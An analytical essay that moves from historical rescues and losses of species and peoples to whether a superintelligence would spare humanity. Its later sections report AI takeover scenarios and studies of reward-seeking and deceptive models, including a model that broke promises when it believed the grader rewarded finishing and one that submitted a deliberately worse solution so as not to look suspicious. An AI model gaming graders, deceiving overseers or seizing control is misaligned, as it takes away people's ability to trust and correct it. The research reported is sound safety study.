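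By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already believed slavery was wrong, but before the 1780s there was no real constituency for acting on that belief. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes people who read about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He argues that holding a value is quite different from feeling compelled to act on it, and that people usually feel compelled only selectively.

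The Dissenters also had votes. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the two main parties in elections from 1835 to 1857 was between 4 and 16 points, so neither party could safely lose their support. Habit also helped sustain the campaign against the slave trade, since the Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821. When critics tried to withdraw the African squadron in 1850, Parliament voted them down.

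The economic historians Gwee and Tan examined how members of Parliament voted on the patrols and found that principled opposition to the slave trade mattered most, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At their peak around 1850, the patrols occupied more than 14% of the navy's fleet. Together with Kaufmann and Pape's work, this makes a narrow economic motive hard to believe, whatever the mixture of piety, guilt and pride behind the patrols.

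The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. Britain lacked control because a captain could escape a search by raising the flag of a country that hadn't agreed to searches of its ships, often the American flag. The number of people shipped collapsed only when the importing countries enforced their own bans. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) points out that Brazil had outlawed the trade in 1831 to no effect, and that British force worked in 1850 largely because Brazil's government was by then able and willing to enforce a ban.

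A society with a strong motive to protect the weak can still act on it unevenly. Britain borrowed £20 million, about 5% of a year's national income, to free more than 800,000 people in the 1830s, but left the Moriori in slavery in its own territory until 1863. No movement in Britain was campaigning for them.

### "Whatever the cost"

One way to make up for uneven concern is to require protection by law, so that it doesn't depend on people caring about each species. The United States tried this with the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which bars federal agencies from carrying out, funding or permitting anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species, however obscure.

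In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam there. A law student, Hiram Hill, and his professor sued under the Endangered Species Act to protect the fish. By the time *TVA v. Hill* reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost finished and the project had cost about $100 million. In June 1978 the Court ruled six to three in favor of protecting the fish. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant "to halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost".

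Within months, Congress created a committee of senior officials, soon known as the God Squad, that could exempt projects from the rule. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, because the dam's benefits didn't justify even the small amount left to spend on it. The dam's supporters then slipped an exemption into a spending bill, which President Carter signed that September. The "whatever the cost" rule had held up the dam for fifteen months.

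The fish survived anyway. Biologists had already moved some to another river and later found more elsewhere, and the government took it off the list in 2022. In 2025 researchers concluded that it was a population of the stargazing darter rather than a separate species.

The Endangered Species Committee has rarely used its power to grant exemptions. Before it does so, it must normally find that a project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The committee granted an exemption in 1979 for a dam that threatened the whooping crane, and another in 1992 for logging in the forests of the northern spotted owl. The crane survived, and the government withdrew the owl exemption after a lawsuit, according to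 *The God Squad from Hell* by NRDC, a campaign group that opposes such exemptions.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least once a quarter, but it didn't meet that year. It met on 31 March 2026 for the first time since 1992 and voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico. Greene (2026) counts this as the third exemption in nearly fifty years. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had asked for the exemption while the United States was at war with Iran. His reason was that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened the country's energy supplies (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*).

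Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026) points out that the committee used a clause no one had invoked before. Under the clause, the committee must grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that national security requires one, so it didn't have to weigh the oil against the animals. The most vulnerable of these animals is Rice's whale. Government scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 remained, and in 2025 they concluded that drilling could threaten the species' survival unless companies took precautions, chiefly against hitting whales with ships. The companies had kept producing oil while following the existing rules.

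Several groups have sued over the exemption, which covers existing leases and any issued through 2029. In June a judge dismissed a separate challenge to the 2025 analysis because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The administration has also proposed four rule changes that would give economic considerations more weight, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026).

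The Act has therefore constrained ordinary officials quite well, but it has constrained the people at the top only as long as they accepted it. It still helps a good deal. There have been only three exemptions in half a century, and without the Act hardly anyone would have spent five years defending a small fish that few people had heard of.

### Six conditions for a rescue

Six things might separate the rescues from the losses:

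1. Someone values the creature's or people's survival for its own sake.
2. They learn of the danger in time.
3. They control those doing the harm.
4. No powerful party gains much from the loss.
5. They keep the effort up.
6. They want the living thing, and would not settle for a specimen or a record.

The table compares six rescues with six losses. A dash means that no rescue effort had begun.

| Case | Valued for itself | Known in time | Harm under control | No powerful gainer | Kept up | Living thing wanted |
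|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rescues** | | | | | | |
| American bison | Partly | Just | Yes, by 1900 | Yes, by 1900 | Yes | Yes, after 1886 |
| Iberian lynx | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Sentinelese | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last Tanaru man | Yes | For him only | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Victims of the slave trade | Disputed | Yes | Not for decades | No | Yes | Yes |
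| Snail darter | By a few | Yes | No, but moved | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Losses** | | | | | | |
| Bramble Cay melomys | Hardly | Yes | Could be moved | Yes | – | – |
| Guam flycatcher | Yes | No | Could be caged | Yes | – | Yes |
| Beothuk | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Thylacine | By a few | Yes | Yes | No | – | Partly |
| People France freed in the 1790s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
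| Great auk, 1844 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No |

These cases were chosen because they are well documented and illustrative, and anyone filling in the table already knows how each one ended. The table therefore can't give the odds of a rescue, but one clear rescue without a given condition is enough to show that the condition isn't necessary.

**Valuing survival.** This was the main condition missing in the case of the melomys, since no one with influence pressed for its rescue. The condition as worded is too strict, though. In every rescue someone with influence had a reason to want the victims alive, but the reason wasn't always affection or respect for them. Some bison ranchers wanted money, the owners of Przewalski's horses wanted exhibits, and many abolitionists wanted to redeem England.

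Whether the powerful saved the weak sometimes depended on whether they learned of the danger in time. After the Second World War, brown tree snakes reached Guam, probably in military cargo, and the island's forest birds began to vanish. Biologists suspected disease or pesticides until Julie Savidge identified the snakes as the cause in the 1980s. Zoos and local wildlife officers caught the last Guam rails and kingfishers in time to breed them, and both species survive. The Guam flycatcher had disappeared by about 1984, before anyone could catch and breed it. A standing law can partly make up for ignorance, since a nature reserve protects species that nobody yet knows are in danger.

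Rescuers need **control** over the threat unless they can move the victims somewhere safe. Newfoundland's governors lacked that control when they tried to protect the Beothuk. Britain lacked it over slavers under foreign flags, and its campaign against the slave trade made limited headway until other governments enforced their bans. Biologists could move the snail darter and the Guam rail to safety, but this is possible far more often for small animals than for peoples.

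Rescue is easier when **no one powerful gains from the loss of the weak**. This was the main condition the thylacine lacked, since sheep owners wanted it gone. But the condition clearly isn't necessary. Parliament overrode the slave traders and bought out the planters, and Brazil kept the Tanaru land from farmers who wanted it. A strong enough motive will overcome such opposition, but one worth only a billionth of a society's income would have failed in both cases.

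Protection seems to need sustained support for as long as the threat lasts, which for isolated peoples and most endangered species means indefinitely. France freed its colonial slaves in the 1790s, but Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. French planters had a great deal to gain from this, but British planters had as much to gain and never got their slaves back. The difference was that Britain had a permanent bloc of voters who would punish any government that weakened, while in France one man could reverse the policy. The people Napoleon tried to re-enslave in Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti, but those in Guadeloupe stayed in slavery until 1848.

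**Wanting the living thing.** The great auk mainly lacked people who wanted it alive, because the collectors who paid for the last birds were content with stuffed ones. Hornaday felt much the same about bison in 1886. He later started a herd, which he would have had no reason to do if his museum display had satisfied him.

Meeting all six conditions still doesn't guarantee success. By 1908, the heath hen, a grouse of the American east coast, was down to fewer than 100 birds on Martha's Vineyard. Massachusetts gave it a reserve and wardens, local people were fond of it, and hardly anyone gained from its loss. By 1916 there were about 2,000. That spring a fire burned through the breeding grounds, followed by a hard winter, an influx of hawks and a poultry disease. The last bird, a male, was last seen in March 1932.

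## Which causes of past losses would a superintelligence escape?

A single superintelligence in full control would probably escape ignorance, scarce attention and weak control over its agents. It would still be tempted to take land, and would still fear its victims, until it had grown well beyond Earth. Competition is harder to escape, because rival AIs could each have reason to wreck Earth even if they would all rather keep people alive.

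### Ignorance and scarce attention

The Guam flycatcher died out partly because biologists suspected disease and pesticides until it was too late to catch any birds. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to make that kind of mistake about people. It could learn what humans need to stay alive from any medical textbook, and predicting how much a factory will heat the air is easier than designing the factory.

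But the Australian government listed the melomys as endangered nine years before the last sighting and still did nothing to save it. This fits Greenblatt's concession that human organisations almost never carry out tiny, cheap priorities. In his notes for Redwood Research, he attributes this partly to transaction costs, the effort of noticing a task, deciding to do it and finding someone to do it.

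Transaction costs can exceed the cost of the task itself. Suppose a government values a rodent's survival at $500,000 and a rescue costs $260,000. If getting the plan through three departments takes another $300,000 of officials' time, the total comes to $560,000, which is more than the government would spend, and the rodent dies.

American spending on endangered species shows how uneven attention can be. About half of the roughly $1.2 billion a year goes to salmon and steelhead trout, according to Fortune (2024), while the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020. The biologist Leah Gerber calculated that moving money from the 50 most overfunded species would end the funding deficits of more than 180 others without extra spending, as ASU News (2016) reports. But total funding was also too low. Gerber told The Wildlife Society that agencies had less than a quarter of the money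 needed for all the species she studied.

Greenblatt thinks AIs running a massive industrial expansion might do better than human organisations. He calls it plausible but unlikely that they would want to keep humans alive and never get around to it. One reason to agree is that an AI could run more minds. If they were as efficient as brains, a million of them could work full time on human survival using one person's share of Earth's sunlight. Another is that the AI would already be planning where to put factories and how to get rid of their heat, and keeping people alive would be one more constraint on that plan.

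The AI would be busiest and have the least spare computing power during the takeover and the first weeks of growth. Much of the damage to Earth could happen then.

Humanity would also be easier to notice than a snail. Just 47 species received nearly 40% of the world's funding for single-species projects, according to Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*. Humanity looks more like one of those 47 than one of the tens of thousands that got nothing, because it built the AI and there is only one humanity. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, makes a similar point about the comparison with billionaires in the comments on his *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that many problems have so many instances that no billionaire could afford to solve them all, but preserving humanity is a single problem.

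A commenter asked whether humanity might matter no more to a superintelligence than one individual does to a billionaire. That could be true of an AI that had met thousands of civilisations, but a superintelligence would probably know of only one when it decided what to do with Earth.

### Control over agents

A superintelligence would have far better control over its workers than Britain had over its settlers in Tasmania. Orders from London took months to arrive, while a signal from Earth would reach a solar collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun in about 12 minutes at most. A governor also relied on people who had farms and fortunes of their own, whereas an AI could use copies of itself or machines with no interests.

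A superintelligence might have less control over the new AIs it built. Nesov's forecast that humanity would survive indefinitely depends on AIs being able to keep their values from drifting as they create successors, but a misaligned AI would show that creators can fail to pass on their values.

### Land, labour and fear

Nesov also argues that past extinctions are a poor guide to what AIs would do. Now that people care about preservation, the species in danger are, in his view, those that are hard to preserve. It may be hard to make people aware of the damage they are doing, to coordinate a rescue, or to tolerate the harm a species does to human activities. Factory-farmed animals, by contrast, suffer because people have a use for them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and therefore no reason to exploit them. With a large enough advantage, it could also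 keep them safe and comfortable using very few resources.

Nesov accepts that the argument fails unless the AI cares at least slightly about humanity. He compares the concern needed to what people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we would probably save from extinction if doing so were completely safe and took almost no resources. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 20%, and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe at about 2%. In most of the other cases, he expects people to live well but without power.

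One commenter replied that humanity has a bad record of making even small sacrifices, citing Indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AIs trained on human data would be any better. The commenter added that you have to want something enough to make it happen. Another reader answered that people do devote some effort to endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity.

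Whether Nesov is right about species depends on what you count as a cost. If you count only money and land, the melomys and the forest skink are clear counterexamples, as are many of the species that Gerber's reallocation would have helped. If you also count the effort of noticing and coordinating, he is right almost by definition, since every failed rescue must have met some obstacle. This broader definition still helps his case, because a single superintelligence would find noticing and coordinating easy.

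His point about exploitation holds for labour. The Moriori's captors wanted slaves, and Californians took Native children as servants, but an AI with a robot workforce would need neither. It doesn't hold for land, because the settlers of Tasmania wanted the hunting grounds and had little use for the labour of the people who hunted there. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined future where robots produce and consume most of the world's goods. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Nobody sets out to kill the remaining humans, but most of them starve within a few years of the end of farming.

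An AI would outgrow its need for land much faster than a sheep farmer would. The disputed pasture might be all the farmer ever owned, whereas Earth would be nearly all an AI had at first but only a tiny part of what it could later reach. The AI would therefore be most tempted to strip the planet at the start. Nesov agrees that it would have to decide to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve.

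Fear would fade in much the same way. Settlers had some reason to fear raids, but an AI with complete dominance would have very little to fear from people.

### How rivals could wreck Earth without wanting to

A delay that barely affects AI society as a whole can make a single AI lose its position. This is why Christiano, in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers conflict between AIs more likely than complete indifference to kill humanity.

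Suppose again that two AIs have equally large industries that double every week, and that their final shares depend on which one is ahead when the race for space begins.

1. Keeping Earth livable would delay each AI by a month.
2. If both wait, neither falls behind. The delay costs them a tiny share of the galaxies, which both would happily give up to save humanity.
3. If only one waits, its share falls to about 5% and the other takes the rest.
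4. One AI's factories are enough to ruin Earth, so the AI that waited loses its position and the humans die anyway.

| | The rival waits | The rival builds at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **This AI waits** | It gets 50% and humans live | It gets 5% and humans die |
| **This AI builds at full speed** | It gets 95% and humans die | It gets 50% and humans die |

Each AI gets a share 45 percentage points larger by building at full speed, whatever its rival does. If both build at full speed, each gets half, the same as if both had waited, but humanity does not survive. Even when an AI expects its rival to wait, it would have to value human survival at more than 45% of everything it could reach in order to wait too, which is 450 million times the billionth that is supposed to be enough.

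Letting the AIs watch each other helps, but less than you might hope. If the rival notices and starts building at full speed after one day, the AI that moved first still ends up with about 52.5%. Its gain of 2.5 points is 25 million times a billionth. Retaliation therefore has to take away the gain, not just match the first AI's pace.

Adding more AIs makes the problem worse. If there are 100 of them and each has an independent 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 37%. Greenblatt also expects that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from killing people on a huge scale, perhaps with a pandemic.

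In an experiment by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), described in *Social Priors*, adding one antisocial AI agent to a group was enough to exhaust a shared resource. The researchers trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use chatbots. One set of documents said that users mostly want to exploit others. When a copy trained on this set joined four agents that could normally share the resource sustainably, the resource ran out within 12 months in all 15 groups. In every run, the antisocial agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the added agent had instead been trained on documents saying that users want to help people, the resource lasted in 14 of the 15 groups.

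These agents are far weaker than a superintelligence, but greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that it could make the problem worse, because more capable agents exploit opportunities faster and so destabilise existing arrangements sooner. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice from them.

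Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, and he suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive lead. If Soares is right, the winning AI wouldn't have to compete with anyone, and people's lives would depend on that AI's goals.

### Could rival AIs bind themselves?

AIs might escape the race by making agreements that they couldn't break. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In its version of the dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the models played a game only once, they always defected. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts about payments or hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance.

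If a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give them 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. But the rules of the game guaranteed these transfers, and rival superintelligences would have to find their own way to guarantee them.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how AIs might make credible commitments to each other. They could inspect each other's internal workings to check that a promise is sincere. This would be hard if they are as messy inside as today's models, since people still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. An AI could also secretly set something up elsewhere before rebuilding itself to be easy to read, and the inspection could miss it.

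The AIs could instead build an arbiter together, a much more capable system that judges whether each of them will keep its word. If they all watched it being built, none could easily rig it, but it might use a lot of computing power. Or they could punish any AI that breaks a promise. That works while they expect to keep dealing with each other, but the temptation to cheat grows when one betrayal could eliminate the other side.

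None of this is ready to use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that letting AIs read each other's code can build trust in theory but has no practical applications yet. It also warns that AIs able to bind themselves could commit to incompatible demands and end up in conflict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists technical problems that countries would have to solve before they could prove to each other that their AI systems have certain properties.

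AIs that are very similar might not need a contract. If each expects the other to make the same choice, it can ignore the outcomes where they differ and compare only both waiting with both building. But they would have to be extremely similar. If each values human survival at a millionth of everything, then in the example above, waiting makes sense only if the chance that the other chooses differently is below about one in 900,000.

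An agreement made only to save humanity would have to be almost as reliable. With the same millionth at stake, an AI should sign only if the chance of its rival cheating is below about two in a million. But AIs would have much stronger reasons to make peace. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, an AI should sign a peace treaty if the chance of cheating is below about 11%. Once AIs had that treaty, they would give up almost nothing by adding a clause to spare Earth.

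Someone would still have to ask for that clause. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* expects rival AIs to join in disempowering humans, noting that colonial powers also fought each other constantly. In the 1880s, European governments settled many of their claims in Africa by negotiating with one another, without including any African rulers.

### Who would speak up?

In most of the rescues, somebody inside the powerful society took the side of the weak. British Dissenters petitioned Parliament, and a law student sued to save a fish. The victims could sometimes make themselves heard, as the exiles at Wybalenna did when they petitioned Queen Victoria. The rulers were also human, so even Arthur, who had directed the war in Tasmania, could come to regret what he had done.

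Outsiders also made some killers more careful. In Rwanda, the killers generally avoided large massacres in front of foreigners. After an AI takeover, there might be no outsiders with any power, and no voters or courts to appeal to. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people protest, but they have no economic or political power and the robots greatly outnumber them.

Among several AIs, one might care about humans even if the others didn't. If ten AIs each had an independent 20% chance of caring, the chance that at least one did would be 89%. If they could make binding agreements, that one could offer the others something in return for waiting, and they would lose very little by waiting a month. But AIs with similar training would probably have similar values, so the chance that none of them cared would be higher than 11%.

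## Is an AI likely to come out of training with the concern it would need?

An AI could plausibly come out of training with slight concern for humans, but nobody knows yet how likely that is. The best argument for this rests on a single example, humanity, and the strongest objection is that human kindness grew out of conditions that training doesn't reproduce. Experiments on today's models show that training can spread good motives as well as bad ones. But these experiments would hardly detect a motive as weak as the one the low-cost argument relies on, and they can't show what an AI would do once it no longer depended on human approval.

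### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring at least slightly about whether existing weak creatures get what they want. Someone who is kind in this sense wants existing cows to do well by the cows' own standards, while someone who only enjoys looking at cows might replace them with prettier ones. Soares calls this "pseudokindness", because an AI could spend resources satisfying weak creatures' preferences in ways that few people would call kind.

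Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, have this concern. He thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weak creatures want, which is more than a thousand times the share an AI would probably need to give up. Spending on wildlife roughly supports him. In 2012 people were spending about 44 millionths of world output just on managing protected sites for birds, though some of that money was presumably meant to preserve scenery.

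Christiano argues that a mind with many motives has more chances to be kind. This argument is strongest if the motives arise independently. Suppose an AI has 1,000 motives and each has a 0.5% chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one motive is kind is 99.3%. If a single accident of training determines whether all of them are kind or none are, the probability is 0.5%. One training process shapes all of an AI's motives, so the true probability is probably between these two figures, but nobody knows where.

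Christiano adds that selection would hardly act against slight kindness. An AI that devotes a billionth of its effort to being kind is only a billionth worse at everything else. If each training update made kind responses a billionth less common, they would still have 37% of their original frequency after a billion updates, and training runs are far shorter than that. He concludes that whether a mind ends up slightly kind depends on accidental details of how it forms. He would accept an estimate of about 50%, or somewhat lower, for the chance that an AI ends up slightly kind, but thinks a chance near zero "seems like a joke".

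### How much can one example prove?

Critics object that a single example can't outweigh good reasons to think kindness is rare. Christiano replies that those reasons are guesses about minds nobody has studied. A calculation shows how strong his reply is. It compares three hypotheses, starting with a 90% probability that kindness is rare everywhere and then updating on the fact that humans are kind.

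| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all intelligent minds are slightly kind | 5% | 49% |
| Half of evolved minds are, but only one AI in 1,000 | 5% | 49% |
| Only one mind in 1,000 is, whether evolved or trained | 90% | 2% |

So one example can overturn a confident guess, but it doesn't change how likely the first two hypotheses are relative to each other. Others in the debate describe Yudkowsky's view as close to the second hypothesis, that kindness may be fairly common among evolved creatures but is practically absent from AIs trained by current methods. One reader said that Christiano had raised their estimate of kindness among evolved aliens but hadn't changed their mind about AIs.

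Another objection is that Christiano singles out kindness because humans happen to have it, which is no reason to expect it in an AI. Humans also happen to like ice cream, and nobody infers that aliens do. Christiano answers that any species building a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so the question doesn't come from human quirks. This is a good reply for kindness in general, but a weaker one if people count only the human form of kindness, since that form may well be a quirk.

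Some people explain human kindness as a by-product of instincts for looking after babies and relatives. Christiano replies that developers select AIs for doing things people like, and that this could produce kindness as a by-product too. He also thinks humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than AIs do. He is right that a by-product can still be likely. But a system selected for pleasing people could just as easily end up wanting their approval as caring about them.

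The last objection is that kindness is only one of countless possible motives, so a mind should be expected to give it far less than a trillionth of its resources. Christiano's answer seems decisive for evolved minds. Humans give weak creatures more than a millionth of their resources, so their motives can't have been drawn at random from all possible ones. He also rejects the claim that people must solve alignment before an AI could be slightly kind, since humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so.

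### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. Christiano sums up the list roughly as follows:

- Early humans needed to trade favours.
- They weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours or kinship.
- They were usually allied with the people living near them.
- They predicted what others would do by empathising with them.
- They developed religion and a belief in objective morality.
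- Evolution did little to reshape them once they had become intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares expand on several of these on their book's website. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they add that members of a tribe had a limited ability to deceive one another, so being decent was safer than faking it. *Human Values Are Contingent* traces empathy to primates that learned to predict other apes and then used the same mental machinery to think about themselves. A brain that works this way may wince at someone else's pain, but a different mind could predict that pain accurately without wincing.

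Soares argues in *niceness is unnatural* that there are many ways to get the benefits kindness gave our ancestors without being kind. For instance, an AI could keep perfect records of who had helped it, and help only those likely to help it in return. He thinks human kindness also depends on details of the brain, including its slow neurons and limited energy, and that a mind that differed in those details probably wouldn't be nice in any way that matters to us.

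Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. He argues that if ten different things each make a species kinder, another species will probably have some of them, or others like them. The disagreement depends on how the accidents combine. Suppose there are ten independent accidents, each with an even chance of happening. If kindness requires all ten, it appears in one species in 1,024. If any one is enough, it appears in 99.9% of them. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires something like the first rule and Christiano's something like the second, but neither has shown which rule is right.

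Christiano also lists accidents that might make AIs kind. AIs learn to imitate humans, who are often kind, and people expect AIs to appear kind and reward them for it. Imitation is probably the most important. A language model begins by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so it learns how both kind and cruel people talk and reason. One commenter therefore expected an AI built on such a model to start out about as kind as humans. Another replied that people usually say kind things because they want to be kind, whereas a model may produce the same words for quite different reasons.

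### Are humans kind in the relevant sense?

Soares doubts that humans satisfy Christiano's definition of kindness. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. He thinks people who help weaker creatures nearly always want to push them towards the helpers' own ideals. If he is right, humans, the only known example of kindness, don't show that kindness in Christiano's sense exists.

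Christiano answers that most people would try something different if they saw that a creature hated their help. He thinks ordinary respect for what others want includes leaving them to run their own lives, and that you don't need deep philosophy to avoid killing those you mean to help. India's decision to stop bringing gifts to the Sentinelese supports his view.

Soares conceded that a mind's drives might commonly turn out to include caring about creatures that already exist, and that the chance was at least one in 1,000. His view was still far from Christiano's, since he was about 90% sure that people would end up dead if AIs took over, not counting any copies of them that aliens might buy.

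### What if kindness costs the AI reward?

Christiano accepts one argument against his view, which is that humans stopped evolving much after they became intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would stop being kind.

Some training already looks a little like this. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes where an automated scorer checks only whether an AI completed its task. The scorer rewards finishing even when a person watching would have wanted the AI to stop, so an AI that pauses out of consideration for someone gets a lower score.

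The mathematics of how training changes a model shows when this matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens to a model's traits as reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely. They found that a trait's average level in the model's responses changes according to an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that you can read off the responses themselves, the equation is

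change in trait level = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 10% of responses are kind and an update makes them 1% more common. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.01 − 0.1 = 0.001, so kindness rises from 10% to 10.1%.

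Under the equation, the trait can become more or less common even if developers don't reward or punish it directly. It can spread because it tends to occur in responses that earn reward for other reasons, just as a gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only quality. A trait positively correlated with quality still became more common, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer.

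They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed over 100 updates.

This weakens Christiano's claim that selection would not remove a trace of kindness. Training may barely penalize kindness itself but still make it rarer if kind responses tend to be slower or more cautious. If kind responses became 0.1% less common with each update, then after 10,000 updates they would be about 1/22,000 as common as at the start. A trait that began in 10% of responses would then appear in four or five per million. That is still much more than a billionth, but a motive that rare might never influence an important decision.

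The equation also offers some protection, because training can't directly reward or punish a response that the model never gives. No training task lets an AI choose between humanity and a few galaxies, so whatever it would do with that choice must come from motives that training shaped in decisions with much lower stakes.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found in 318 training runs that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, when it has mostly learned to copy good examples, helps to predict its behaviour afterwards. But the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during reinforcement learning. The developers predicted these changes better when they also considered how much reward each behaviour tended to earn. Changing the reward suppressed misbehaviour about as much as they had predicted, so developers have some means of keeping a trait they want, provided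 they can measure it.

Selection might continue after a takeover, as AIs build other AIs. One commenter feared that competition would erode tiny amounts of caring, because AIs that seized resources more ruthlessly would leave more successors. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cares about its long-run power can compete just as hard as a ruthless one and be kind later. Humans would benefit from that later kindness only if they survived until the competition ended.

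### Learning to please the grader

Training could make a model care about scoring well instead of about people. The two kinds of model will act the same way as long as the grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewards caring about people. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart.

Researchers trained two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. Both versions came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In each pair, one copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave every copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

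| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it thought honesty would score well, and very dishonest when it thought dishonesty would. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the model sided with the grader over users and developers more often, on average, as training went on. Its choices between two parties who weren't graders changed much less. In a separate test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's wishes by 33 percentage points, while a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

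Other models show signs of the same thing without any invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a report on the model's behaviour and risks. It describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after that stage of training, and didn't find the effect. Redwood Research also says in *Fitness-Seekers* that it is "far from certain" that models will come to care about whatever gets them through training. Developers can reduce the pressure with "inoculation prompting", telling a model during training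 that a shortcut is allowed so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy its instructions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that suits one kind helps 1% of the time, but working out what the grader rewards helps nearly always. Kindness helps only on tasks whose designers thought to reward it.

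An AI that wanted only reward would have little reason to spare people after a takeover, because it could seize control of the scoring process and would then no longer need anyone's approval. An AI that pursued reward as a means to something else would not need approval either, since people could no longer retrain it or switch it off.

### Good traits can spread too

Researchers at OpenAI have shown that the same kind of training can improve a model's behaviour well beyond the situations it practised. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and avoiding unnecessary risk. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and ordinary tasks for the rest. A second model got the same amount of training on ordinary tasks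 alone.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to people, and it averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three. In another experiment, the extra 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, and the resulting model still cheated less when writing code and deceived people less in its reasoning.

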